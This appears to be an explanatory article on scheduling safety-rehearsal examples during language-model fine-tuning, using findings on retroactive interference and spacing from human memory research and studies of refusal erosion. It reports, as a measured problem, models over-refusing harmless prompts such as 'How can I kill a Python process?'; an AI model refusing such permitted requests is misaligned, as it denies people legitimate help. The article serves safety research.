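# When to rehearse safety behavior during fine-tuning: what research on spacing, interleaving and interference suggests

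## Safety behavior in fine-tuning and the question of timing

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text and then, in shorter stages, on examples of how it should respond to people. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller dataset to teach it a subject, a format or a kind of work. This is routine, but a model that used to refuse dangerous requests often refuses fewer of them afterwards, even when the new data contained nothing harmful. Developers commonly respond by mixing some safety examples into the new data. Researchers have studied how many examples to add and which ones to choose. A separate question is when during fine-tuning the model should see them. Psychologists have studied the timing of review in human memory for more than a century, and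 three of their findings suggest answers that can be tested in experiments on neural networks.

### How fine-tuning works

In supervised fine-tuning, each training example pairs a prompt x with the response y that the model should give. The loss is −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where π is the model's output distribution. This is the sum of the negative log probabilities the model assigns to each token of the response, given the prompt and the response tokens before it. The loss is lower when the model is more likely to write that response, so reducing it trains the model to imitate the examples.

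Models can learn refusals the same way. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers plus 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Afterwards, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models refused more than 90% of harmful test prompts, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model refused more than 75%. Full-scale recipes use similar proportions. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents the open model of that name, lists 89,642 safety prompts among the 2,268,468 in the fine-tuning mix of its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, about 4%. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared training on plain supervised examples with two other methods, training on examples that include written-out reasoning and preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. They found that the method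 changes how a model computes a refusal internally. Safety behavior here means what a model learned to do for safety, by any method, chiefly refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

Training takes the examples in batches of, say, 32. In each training step, the program computes the gradient for one batch, the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, write this step as θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ, meaning that the new parameters are the old ones minus the learning rate η times the gradient g. The learning rate sets the size of the move. It usually climbs during a short warm-up at the start of a run and then falls, often to zero.

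Many fine-tuning runs keep the original parameters fixed and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or almost 17 million numbers, an adapter of rank 16 adds the product of two thin matrices, B with 16 columns and A with 16 rows. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the result as W′ = W + (α/r)BA, where r is the rank and α is a fixed scaling factor. Only A and B change during training, and together they hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the original matrix. Training so few numbers reduces the computing resources a run needs, but it does not protect refusals, because the model uses W′ to produce its answers and a small addition can change them.

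### Measuring safety behavior

Safety behavior can fail in two ways, each with its own test. One test measures attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. To calculate it, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, gave each model 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and had a second model, trained as a judge, label each answer harmful or safe.

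Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, often ones that resemble harmful requests. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) tested for it with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", where "kill" means to stop a computer program. The over-refusal rate is the share of such prompts that the model refuses. Here too, a classifier usually identifies the refusals.

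The attack success rate and the refusal rate on harmless prompts can each be misleading alone. For example, a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments with Mistral-7B, training on refusals alongside the new tasks lowered the attack success rate from 52.1% to 1.0%, but raised the refusal rate on difficult harmless prompts in another collection, OR-Bench, from 13.0% to 66.4%. Results also depend on when the model is tested. In Lu and colleagues' smallest model, the probability of refusing a plain question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training.

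### Rehearsal, and the question of when

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned models on three harmless tasks in a row (completing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions) in all six possible orders. With no safety examples in the data, the attack success rate was higher at the end than at the start every time. On average, it rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B.

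The remedy is rehearsal, or replay, which means training the model again on examples of what it learned earlier while it learns new material. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) call mixing in safety data a widely used strategy and report its effect over the course of training. They trained a Llama 3 model on school mathematics. Its share of harmful responses to one set of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around refusals) rose from 10.5% to 21.5% within 3,000 steps and to 22.9% by step 7,000. In a second run, where safety examples made up a tenth of the data, the share of harmful responses fell below 1% by step 3,000 and stayed low.

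The replay fraction is the share of training examples, in a batch or in a whole run, that are rehearsal examples. A schedule is the rule that determines at which training steps rehearsal examples appear, and how many. Most experiments on safety rehearsal shuffle the rehearsal examples in with the task examples. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado shuffled 500 rehearsal examples with 5,000 task examples, so the number of rehearsal examples in each batch of 16 varied by chance around an average of about 1.5. Shuffling is also a schedule, and a study that uses only shuffling can show that rehearsal helps but not whether its timing matters.

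If the safety examples, task data, number of steps and batch size are all fixed, the remaining question is at which steps the safety examples should appear. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) provides a useful notation from work on pretraining. Let γ(t) be the share of the chosen data in the batch at step t. If those data make up a share α of a run of T steps, then every permissible schedule satisfies Σγ(t) = αT, and the schedules differ only in how they distribute that fixed sum. In *Learn the Time to Learn*, Klasson, Kjellström and Zhang (2022) studied a related problem, which old tasks to replay at which point in a sequence of new ones, and used a search procedure to find schedules that could beat fixed rules. They used ordinary tasks, so the result is a reason to think that timing can matter, but it is not yet evidence about refusals.

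When to rehearse safety examples within a fine-tuning run is a separate question from which training stage should include them and what order tasks should be trained in. *Olmo 3* describes three stages after pretraining: supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. Safety prompts appear in the data for the first two stages, while the reinforcement-learning data cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) teaches safety before fine-tuning begins and then, as a stress test, fine-tunes on general prompts with no safety examples. In the Ruellan and Benavides-Prado experiments, Llama's final attack success rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order of the three tasks, but that comparison included no rehearsal, so it did not test when rehearsal should happen.

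Evidence about training stages does not carry over directly to steps within a run. A safety stage that follows the task stage normally starts with a fresh learning rate, whereas safety examples at the end of a single run get whatever learning rate remains.

### One run, five schedules

A small example makes the choices concrete. A run has 1,000 steps, each with a batch of 32 examples, which gives 32,000 slots. Safety examples fill 5% of them, or 1,600 slots, and task examples fill the rest. Here are five ways to place the same 1,600:

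- **Even mixing.** Every batch holds one or two safety examples, eight in every five steps. (Random shuffling has the same average, but about a fifth of the batches would then hold none.)
- **All first.** The first 50 batches consist entirely of safety examples, and the remaining 950 steps are pure task training.
- **All last.** The run trains on the task for 950 steps and on safety alone for the final 50.
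- **Ten blocks.** Five steps of pure safety training come in the middle of every hundred steps, leaving a gap of 95 task steps between one block and the next.
- **Expanding gaps.** The run starts with a safety block and has ten in all, again of five steps each, but the gaps between them grow: 20 task steps, then 40, then 60, up to 180. The last block ends at step 950.

Replay makes up 5% of the whole run in all five schedules. Under even mixing, it also makes up about 5% of each batch, but under the other four schedules, each batch contains either no replay or only replay. The schedules therefore differ in batch composition as well as in the gaps between replay. A mixed batch updates the parameters as a compromise between safety and the task, while a batch of only replay updates them for safety alone.

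### The same examples at different strengths

They also differ in how far each example moves the parameters. Luo and colleagues point out that the learning rate implicitly weights each training example, because it multiplies the example's gradient. An example that arrives when the rate is high moves the parameters further than it would later, when the rate is lower.

Suppose the learning rate falls in a straight line from its peak to zero at step 1,000. *Reasoning Core* (2026) used this shape for fine-tuning, with no warm-up. The average rate is half the peak, so the rates of all 1,000 steps add up to 500 times the peak. The amount of that sum that goes to safety is each step's learning rate times the replay fraction of its batch, added up over all the steps.

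With even mixing, safety gets 5% of every step and so 5% of the total learning rate. Over the first 50 steps, the rate averages 97.5% of its peak, which adds up to 48.75 times the peak out of a total of 500, or 9.75%. Over the last 50, it averages 2.5% of its peak, which adds up to 1.25 out of 500, or 0.25%. The same 1,600 examples therefore get 39 times as much learning rate at the start of the run as at the end. The table adds the other two schedules and two other common learning-rate shapes, a constant rate and a cosine curve that falls slowly, then faster, then slowly again towards zero.

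| Schedule | Constant rate | Linear fall to zero | Cosine fall to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixing | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| All first | 5% | 9.75% | 9.98% |
| All last | 5% | 0.25% | 0.02% |
| Ten blocks | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Expanding gaps | 5% | 6.45% | 6.64% |

A warm-up reduces the advantage of going first. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), following the Olmo 3 recipe, raised the learning rate over the first 3% of the run and then lowered it linearly. In the example, such a warm-up would cut the share for "all first" to about 7% and barely change the share for "all last".

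The summed learning rate is a rough measure of strength, because gradients vary in size and common optimizers rescale them before each step. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, is a further complication. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) show in *Straight to Zero* that under the standard optimizer AdamW, an update's share in the final parameters depends on the whole learning-rate schedule, including later steps. This matters in long pretraining runs but hardly at all in a short fine-tuning run. At the peak rate (0.0002) and weight decay (0.01) that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used, the decay over 1,000 steps would remove only about 0.1% of the first update. The thirty-nine-fold difference is far larger than any such correction.

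A large early dose of safety training may not work best, because the 950 steps of task training that follow may undo it. Whether early or late training works better can depend on the learning rate schedule alone. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* shows this for mathematics text added to general web text. When the learning rate fell throughout the run, mixing the mathematics in earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. When the learning rate stayed constant, with the same data and data schedules, saving it for the end was best. This result is about loss in ordinary learning, and refusals may not behave the same way, but a lower learning rate shrinks the updates from any kind of example. If "all last" does badly in an experiment with a falling learning rate, the cause may be the position of the safety examples or the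 small updates they received. The experimenter has to vary timing and strength of training separately to tell which.

Later learning can cause people to lose earlier learning, an effect called retroactive interference. This suggests that rehearsal should continue until close to the end of a run, so that little task training follows the last safety example. People also remember material better later when they spread out a fixed amount of study than when they do it all at once. This spacing effect suggests that refusals will last longer if safety examples are spread over the run than if they come in one block. Interleaving, which means alternating between kinds of material instead of finishing one before starting the next, often helps people tell similar things apart. This suggests that closely alternating safety and task examples will teach a model to refuse harmful requests while refusing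 fewer harmless ones.

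## Retroactive interference: how later training displaces earlier learning

Retroactive interference is the loss of earlier learning because of later learning. In proactive interference, earlier learning makes it harder to recall something learned later. Someone who learns Spanish and then Italian shows retroactive interference if Italian words come to mind when they try to speak Spanish, and proactive interference if the reverse happens. Decay is loss through the passage of time alone. It has no counterpart in a stored language model, whose parameters don't change until someone trains it again. So if a model refuses fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning is responsible.

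### Experiments with word lists

According to *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition*, the German psychologists Georg Elias Müller and Alfons Pilzecker first demonstrated retroactive interference in 1900. They had people learn two lists of nonsense syllables, either back to back or with a six-minute break between them. *A Historical Review of Diachrony and Semantic Dimensions of Trace in Neurosciences* reports that people who had the break remembered 48% of the syllables, compared with 28% for those who didn't. Müller and Pilzecker concluded that some process in the brain continues after study until a lasting memory has formed, and that new learning disrupts it. They also found that the second list interfered as much when it was unlike the first as when it was similar.

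Evidence for the benefit of a break is mixed. In a 2018 vocabulary experiment, *When Learning Disturbs Memory*, learning a second set of German–Japanese word pairs lowered performance on the first set by up to 20%. The worst time to start the second set varied between people, falling within the first 3 minutes for about 40% of them and between 6 and 12 minutes for about 25%. In *The temporal gradient of retroactive interference*, Quevedo Pütter and Erdfelder note that researchers have repeatedly replicated the benefit of a break, but that some null results cast doubt on it.

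Cox, Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects*, recount an experiment that John McGeoch and William McDonald published in 1931. People learned a list of adjectives until they could recall it perfectly once, then either rested or learned something new. The delay was the same for everyone, so decay could not explain the differences in how much they forgot. People forgot more of the original list when the new material resembled it more closely, but this finding about similarity did not hold up.

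In 1949, the psychologist Charles Osgood worked out when similarity harms and when it helps. He treated each item as a cue paired with a response. Experimenters write A–B for the first list and A–D for the second when the cues return with new responses, such as "knee–bone" followed by "knee–bend". Osgood found a consistent pattern in the experiments of the time:

- If the response stays the same and the cue changes, the second list helps people remember the first, and it helps more when the cues are more alike.
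- If the cue stays the same and the response changes, the second list does harm. It does less harm when the two responses are close in meaning.
- If the cues have nothing in common, the second list has almost no effect, whatever its responses are.

For a language model, the cue is a harmful request and the response is a refusal. On Osgood's account, training a model to answer requests that resemble harmful ones should weaken its refusals, while training it on something unrelated, such as school mathematics, should not affect them.

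### Erased or only out of reach?

McGeoch explained the loss as response competition. Both pairs survive in memory, the cue brings up both responses, and the person gives the stronger one. Most errors should then be intrusions, meaning responses from the wrong list. Arthur Melton and Jean Irwin tested this in 1940 by varying how much people practiced the second list. Intrusions made up only a small part of the loss and became rarer with more practice. Melton and Irwin inferred that learning the second list also weakens the original pairs, a process psychologists call unlearning.

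Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood added evidence for unlearning in 1959. They asked people for both responses to each cue, so the responses did not have to compete. The more people had practiced the second list, the fewer first-list responses they produced. When the two responses were similar in meaning, however, people remembered the first list better than a control group did, and most of them reported linking the cue and both responses in a chain. In *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?*, Hulbert and Anderson (2020) tested first-list words with cues that were in neither list. They still found interference, which competition at the shared cue cannot explain.

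Spontaneous recovery is the return of a lost response after a delay, without further study. It matters to this dispute because an erased pair could not come back. Several older experiments seemed to find it. In one that Cox and colleagues describe, people tested within a day recalled the first list worse than the second, but after a day or more the difference was gone. The first list may have recovered, or the second may only have faded to the same level.

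Cox and colleagues' own experiment favors the view that interference can disappear without the lost responses returning. Eighty people studied two lists of 32 word pairs. Half of the pairs in the first list came back in the second with a new response, and the other half did not come back. On an immediate test, the odds of recalling a first-list response were half as high for the changed pairs as for the others. A day later there was no reliable difference, but overall recall of the first list had dropped.

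Fine-tuning may likewise erase a learned refusal, or it may leave the refusal in the parameters and make another response more likely. If the refusal is still there, a few rehearsal examples may be enough to bring it back; otherwise, rehearsal has to teach it again. A model's parameters do not change without further training, so waiting cannot distinguish these cases. Researchers instead measure how much retraining it takes to restore the old behavior, or look for traces of it in the model's output probabilities.

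### Catastrophic interference in networks

In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on one set of addition facts and then on another. The network quickly lost the first set. They also simulated Barnes and Underwood's word-list experiment, and the network lost the first list far more completely than people had. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, though most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. For comparison, participants in *Does sleep protect memories against interference?* recalled about 15 to 17% fewer of their original word pairs after learning competing ones.

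The usual measure for networks is backward transfer, which Adel (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, defines for a sequence of m tasks as

BWT = (1/(m−1)) Σⱼ (Aₘ,ⱼ − Aⱼ,ⱼ), summed over j = 1 to m−1.

Aⱼ,ⱼ is the accuracy on task j just after the model learned it, and Aₘ,ⱼ is the accuracy on the same task after the whole sequence. A strongly negative average of Aₘ,ⱼ − Aⱼ,ⱼ across tasks means catastrophic forgetting.

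Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, measured such losses for tasks related to safety. They took the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, before any safety training by its developer, and fine-tuned it on a capability task and a safety task, one after the other, for 100 steps each. The capability task was ARC (school science questions), CommonsenseQA, or CommonsenseQA 2 (yes-or-no questions). The safety task was BBQ (multiple-choice questions that can reveal social bias), ToxiGenQA (judging whether a statement is toxic), or SaFeRDialogues (replying gracefully to people who object to an unsafe remark). The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on the first task after fine-tuning on the second.

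| Safety task | Capability task | Safety points lost, safety first | Capability points lost, capability first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | ARC | 43.45 | 1.02 |
| BBQ | CommonsenseQA | 46.85 | 16.87 |
| BBQ | CommonsenseQA 2 | 13.52 | 7.37 |
| ToxiGenQA | ARC | 6.87 | 0.10 |
| ToxiGenQA | CommonsenseQA | 3.98 | −0.05 |
| ToxiGenQA | CommonsenseQA 2 | 38.05 | 9.29 |
| SaFeRDialogues | ARC | 3.21 | 0.38 |
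| SaFeRDialogues | CommonsenseQA | 0.84 | −0.03 |
| SaFeRDialogues | CommonsenseQA 2 | 4.36 | −1.00 |

Performance fell more on the safety task in all nine pairs. This may be partly because pretraining already covers a good deal of school science and common sense, so those skills do not depend on 100 steps of fine-tuning.

The size of the losses fits Osgood's account well, since they were largest where the new task used a similar format but called for different answers. Performance on BBQ fell most after training on ARC and CommonsenseQA, which also ask the model to pick a lettered answer. Performance on ToxiGenQA, which has two possible answers, fell most after training on CommonsenseQA 2, which also has two. However, nine pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Ung and colleagues also suggest that a shared format helped the model retain the capability tasks.

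These are mostly classification tasks, and none of the three safety tasks tests refusal. A model that labels toxic statements correctly may still comply with a harmful request, so we shouldn't use the 43-point loss to predict how much later training would reduce refusals.

Ung and colleagues also trained models a third time, on part of the original safety data. With the number of steps fixed, a random 5% of those data (a little over 100 examples for BBQ) almost restored the original accuracy, with little loss on the capability task. This suggests that much of the first training had survived, but a firmer conclusion would need a comparison with a fresh model trained on the same 5%, which might also do well. The result shows that repair can take few examples, but because the retraining came after the capability task was over, it doesn't show when to rehearse during a run.

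### Why some learning is easier to damage

To explain the uneven losses, Ung and colleagues approximate the change in the old task's loss:

L_A(θ_AB) − L_A(θ_A) ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ ½ ρ(H) ‖Δθ‖²

L_A is the loss on the old task, θ_A is the parameters after training on that task, and θ_AB is the parameters after training on the new task as well. Δθ is the difference between θ_A and θ_AB. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the old loss curves in each direction, and ρ(H) is the curvature in the sharpest direction. The loss on the old task rises by about half the squared size of the parameter change, multiplied by the curvature in the direction of that change. The first-order term is left out on the assumption that training on the old task ended near a minimum, where the slope is close to zero.

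Suppose the old loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A move of 0.1 in the sharp direction raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, while the same move in the flat direction raises it by 0.005. Doubling either move quadruples the increase. How much a model forgets therefore depends on how far training on the new task moves the parameters and how sensitive the old loss is to movement in that direction.

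Ung and colleagues estimated the sharpest curvature for each task. It was markedly higher for BBQ and ToxiGenQA than for the capability tasks, and lower for SaFeRDialogues, which also lost little performance. Curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting, but with only six tasks, this is suggestive at best. A higher learning rate on the second task also caused more forgetting, as the formula predicts, because it makes Δθ larger.

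Under the same approximation, the gradient of the old loss at a displacement Δθ from the minimum is HΔθ. This gradient is close to zero right after safety training, so a rehearsal example then changes the parameters very little. The gradient grows as the new task moves the parameters along sharp directions, and rehearsal corrects more. The approximation therefore implies that safety examples at the very start of a run do little for a model that already refuses well.

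### How fast refusals collapse

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, apply similar mathematics to safety behavior. They ask why fine-tuning on harmless data often damages refusals, when safety seems to depend on a small number of directions in a space of billions of dimensions and a random update would almost certainly miss them.

Their answer is that the path of training bends. If g is the gradient of the new task's loss at the start and ∇g describes how that gradient changes from place to place, then after a short training time t the parameters have moved by about

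θ(t) − θ* ≈ −t g + ½ t² ∇g g,

where θ* is the starting point. The first term is the initial direction of travel, which may avoid the safety-critical directions almost entirely. The second is the bend, and it may not avoid them. Displacement along the safety-critical directions then grows with t². Because damage grows with the square of displacement, it grows with t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply it by 16, so refusals could look stable for a while and then fail quickly.

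The theorem applies to early training and assumes that safety depends on a few sharp directions, that the new task starts out nearly perpendicular to them, and that its curvature pushes training towards them. It also treats training as continuous, whereas real runs take discrete steps with an optimizer such as AdamW. Springer and colleagues' experiments support the first assumption but test the fourth-power growth only indirectly. The researchers also cite earlier work in which refusals dropped sharply within five steps of fine-tuning. That drop may be partly temporary, since old abilities often dip just after training switches to a new task, an effect called the stability gap.

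If the theory holds, rehearsing at equal intervals would leave the model far more exposed late in a run than early. Suppose that rehearsal after each tenth of the run could return the parameters to their starting point along the safety-critical directions without undoing progress on the task. Displacement grows with the square of time, so the first tenth would add 1 unit, the second 4 − 1 = 3, and the last 100 − 81 = 19. Without rehearsal, the total would reach 100. The damage is the square of the displacement, so it would be 1 at the end of the first tenth, 361 at the end of the last, and 10,000 at the end of a run without rehearsal. Regular rehearsal would therefore keep the damage below 4% of that final figure. A falling learning rate would counteract the increase in damage from one interval to the next.

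Fourth-power growth cannot continue for long, and in one long run the rise in harmful responses slowed. When Fang, Zhou and Chen trained a model on school mathematics without rehearsal, almost nine-tenths of the rise came in the first 3,000 of 7,000 steps.

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) tracked the internal activations that accompany refusal in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. During fine-tuning, harmful requests activated these patterns less and less, and the patterns themselves shifted. The researchers argue that this is a specific failure and more than ordinary catastrophic forgetting. But they observed it while training on harmful examples, which pair the old cue with the opposite response. Osgood's account already predicts strong interference in this A–D case, and the result does not show that harmless data have the same effect.

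### What the later training looks like

Ordinary facts offer a cleaner test of whether retention depends on the earlier or the later learning. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models 20 invented facts one after another, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it is cooled. They taught each fact either by repeating one statement in two fixed formats or with 24 varied examples, such as paraphrases, questions and consequences. After the twentieth fact, the 4-billion-parameter model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier 19 if every fact had been taught by repetition, and 46% if every fact had been taught with varied examples.

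To find out which facts' training mattered, they taught a model one fact and then ten more, and varied the two parts separately.

| Training on the first fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Teaching the later facts with varied examples raised the model's subsequent accuracy on questions about the first fact by an average of 37.6 percentage points. Varied examples for the first fact itself made no clear difference.

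The curvature expansion suggests that the repeated statements may have done more damage just because they moved the model's parameters further. O'Neill and colleagues did not control the size of the updates, and they report that repeating one sentence changed the parameters more than the same number of steps on varied examples. If that explains the damage, fine-tuning should change the parameters no more than necessary, and varying the task data is one way to limit the change.

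They also found signs that the forgotten facts were still partly there. In 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact, a plain statement of that fact kept a median of 69% of its original increase in log-probability. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later. Such intrusions explained little of the loss in Melton and Irwin's experiment, but they were common here, which points towards competition. This evidence is indirect because a statement can stay relatively likely without the model being able to use it, and the repeated training may also have harmed the model's general abilities.

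### Rehearsing where interference is greatest

These findings suggest the hypothesis that rehearsal should be most frequent where the new data interfere most with safety behavior. A second experiment by Cox and colleagues, this one in people, offers some support. While studying the second list, one group had to notice whenever a cue returned with a new response and then type the response from the first list. Recalling the old response at that point turned interference into a benefit, and a day later the group remembered first-list responses better for pairs that had changed than for pairs that had not.

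To apply this to fine-tuning, a developer must first know where the interference is. A developer who puts more refusals only around new data that resemble safety data, such as questions about drugs or weapons, would miss any interference from school mathematics, which looks nothing like a harmful request. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models on three harmless datasets, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. A judge model then rated the models' responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

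| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 general instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

In the Qwen model, 100 mathematics problems did more damage than either of the other datasets. In the Llama model they did the least, and with LoRA they did none. The Llama results seem to conflict with Springer and colleagues' claim that some damage is unavoidable. More importantly for scheduling, the order of the datasets, ranked by damage, reversed between the two models, so no ranking of data by content could have been right for both.

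Osgood's account fits the mathematics result only if tasks count as similar when the model treats them alike. A mathematics problem and a harmful request are both instructions from a user, and a model that treats them alike could learn from the first to answer the second. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported a related effect in *Safety Offset Learning*, where harmless data can weaken refusals when it trains a model out of an initial tendency to refuse. This probably does not explain the mathematics result, since models are unlikely to start out refusing arithmetic.

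Looking at the parameters works somewhat better than looking at the text. Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score that weights the parameter change by the curvature of safety behavior, much as the expansion above does. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones, but it missed one set of seemingly ordinary instructions that did serious damage. It was also unreliable with LoRA, which many developers use. Because the score depends on the parameter change, a developer can compute it only once training is under way.

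By then, the developer can also test refusals directly by pausing training periodically to give the model a fixed set of harmful requests, and add rehearsal when the attack success rate rises. The hypothesis stays the same, but the developer relies on a measurement of the model instead of a guess about the data. This approach would have detected the damage in the Qwen model and led to little rehearsal for the Llama model. In Fang, Zhou and Chen's run, it would have put most of the rehearsal in the first 3,000 steps, whereas following the bend in Springer and colleagues' theory would have meant waiting.

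## The spacing effect and whether neural networks show it

Interference is a reason to keep rehearsing for as long as new material damages earlier learning. The spacing effect suggests that the same number of exposures may also leave a more lasting memory when time passes between them.

Experiments on spacing involve two intervals. The gap, or interstudy interval, separates two exposures to the same material, and the retention interval runs from the last exposure to the test. In the standard design, groups differ only in the gap. Everyone studies the same material twice, for the same total time, and takes the test after the same retention interval. Practice without a gap is called massed practice, and the spacing effect is the advantage of spaced practice over massed practice.

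The retention interval has to stay constant because people also remember recent things better. Suppose everyone first studies on Monday and takes a test on Friday. People who review on Thursday have a longer gap between sessions than people who review right after the first session on Monday, but they also saw the material three days more recently. Either difference could explain a higher score. Some experiments that report a spacing effect in artificial systems have this flaw.

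### The evidence in people

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described the spacing effect in 1885. *Parallels between spacing effects during behavioral and cellular learning* (Kornmeier and Sosic-Vasic, 2012) recounts one of his experiments, in which 38 repetitions spread over three days worked as well as 68 massed ones.

*Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) gathered 839 assessments of spaced practice from 317 experiments in 184 articles. Most spacing experiments had varied the gap between study sessions but used a single retention interval. Comparisons across experiments suggested that longer retention intervals call for longer gaps.

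Members of the same group then varied both intervals in one experiment. Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, taught a set of facts to more than 1,350 people, who reviewed them after a gap of up to three and a half months and took a test up to a year later. At every retention interval, scores first rose as the gap grew and then gradually fell. Memory Key, a website about memory research, gives the best gaps:

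| Retention interval | Best gap | Gap as a share of the retention interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1 day | 14% |
| 1 month | 11 days | about a third |
| 70 days | 3 weeks | 30% |
| 1 year | 3 weeks | 6% |

With total study time fixed, the best gap raised recall by 64% and recognition by 26%. Cepeda and colleagues put the best gap at 20 to 40% of a one-week retention interval and 5 to 10% of a one-year interval. A one-day gap is about 14% of a week, slightly below that range, probably because the range comes from a curve fitted across several gaps.

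*Optimizing Distributed Practice* (Cepeda, Coburn and colleagues, 2009) describes two later experiments with retention intervals of up to six months. Scores again rose steeply with the gap and then declined slowly, so a gap that was too short reduced scores more than one that was too long. The best gap improved recall by up to 150%.

One smaller experiment found a much sharper fall. Kornmeier, Spitzer and Sosic-Vasic (2014), in *Very Similar Spacing-Effect Patterns in Very Different Learning/Practice Domains*, had people learn 40 German–Japanese word pairs with gaps from 7 minutes to 24 hours. The 12-hour group retained about 85% of the words they had learned, and the 24-hour group only about 33%. But each group had fewer than about 20 people, and the gaps in the "12-hour" group actually averaged 16 hours, so it would be surprising if another eight hours made that much difference.

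Most of this research used facts and word lists in laboratories. *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning* (Mawson and Kang, 2025) reviewed studies in ordinary classes with gaps of at least a day between sessions, and found 22 reports with 31 effects, covering more than 3,000 learners. On average, spaced practice raised scores by 0.54 standard deviations over massed practice (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.77). The results varied far more than chance would explain. In some studies, the spaced group also had its last session closer to the test, but these studies tended to report smaller effects, so recency probably doesn't account for the average.

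The effect is less dependable for skills. Ebersbach and Barzagar Nazari (2020), in *No Robust Effect of Distributed Practice on the Short- and Long-Term Retention*, taught 235 university students to calculate the number of different ways to order a string of letters such as "abbccc". The students solved eight practice problems, either all in one session or in two sets of four with a gap of 1 or 11 days, and took a test one or five weeks later. The gap made no reliable difference. Students solved an average of 2.53 of the five test problems after one week and 1.63 after five. In an earlier experiment that used word pairs with the same gaps and test delays, a 1-day gap was best for the one-week test and an 11-day gap was best for the five-week test. Ebersbach and Barzagar Nazari suggest that spacing helps people recall facts more reliably than it helps them carry out procedures.

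Refusing is closer to a procedure, since a model has to apply what it learned to requests it has never seen, so the null result is more relevant to safety rehearsal than its size alone would suggest. What counts as a repetition is also unclear. Mawson and Kang excluded several studies in which learners spread a vocabulary list over many sessions but never saw any word twice, because spacing requires repeated exposure to the same item. A fine-tuning run might use each of 1,600 different safety examples only once, in which case spreading them out counts as spacing only if training on one refusal also strengthens the others.

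### Why spacing might help

Psychologists have several explanations for the spacing effect, and more than one may be right. According to deficient-processing theory, people get less out of an immediate repetition, for instance because the material feels familiar and they stop paying attention. Neural network training has a close counterpart. If a model assigns probability p to the correct token, the gradient pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, so a token with probability 0.9 gets one-eighth of the push of a token with probability 0.2. An example repeated just after the model has learned it therefore changes the model less.

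According to encoding-variability theory, spacing helps because surroundings, mood and thoughts change over time. Spaced exposures therefore link the material to more cues, and at least one of them is more likely to be present at the test. The closest thing to a test of this in language models is the experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, which varied the wording of the examples used to teach a fact but not their timing. The varied examples did not clearly help the model retain the fact through later training.

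Study-phase retrieval theory holds that a second exposure helps when it makes the learner recall the first. The theory predicts that an intermediate gap works best, because after a very short gap the first exposure is still active in memory and there is nothing to recall, while after a very long gap the learner can no longer recall it. Supervised fine-tuning involves no such recall, because the training data supply the correct response whether or not the model could have produced it.

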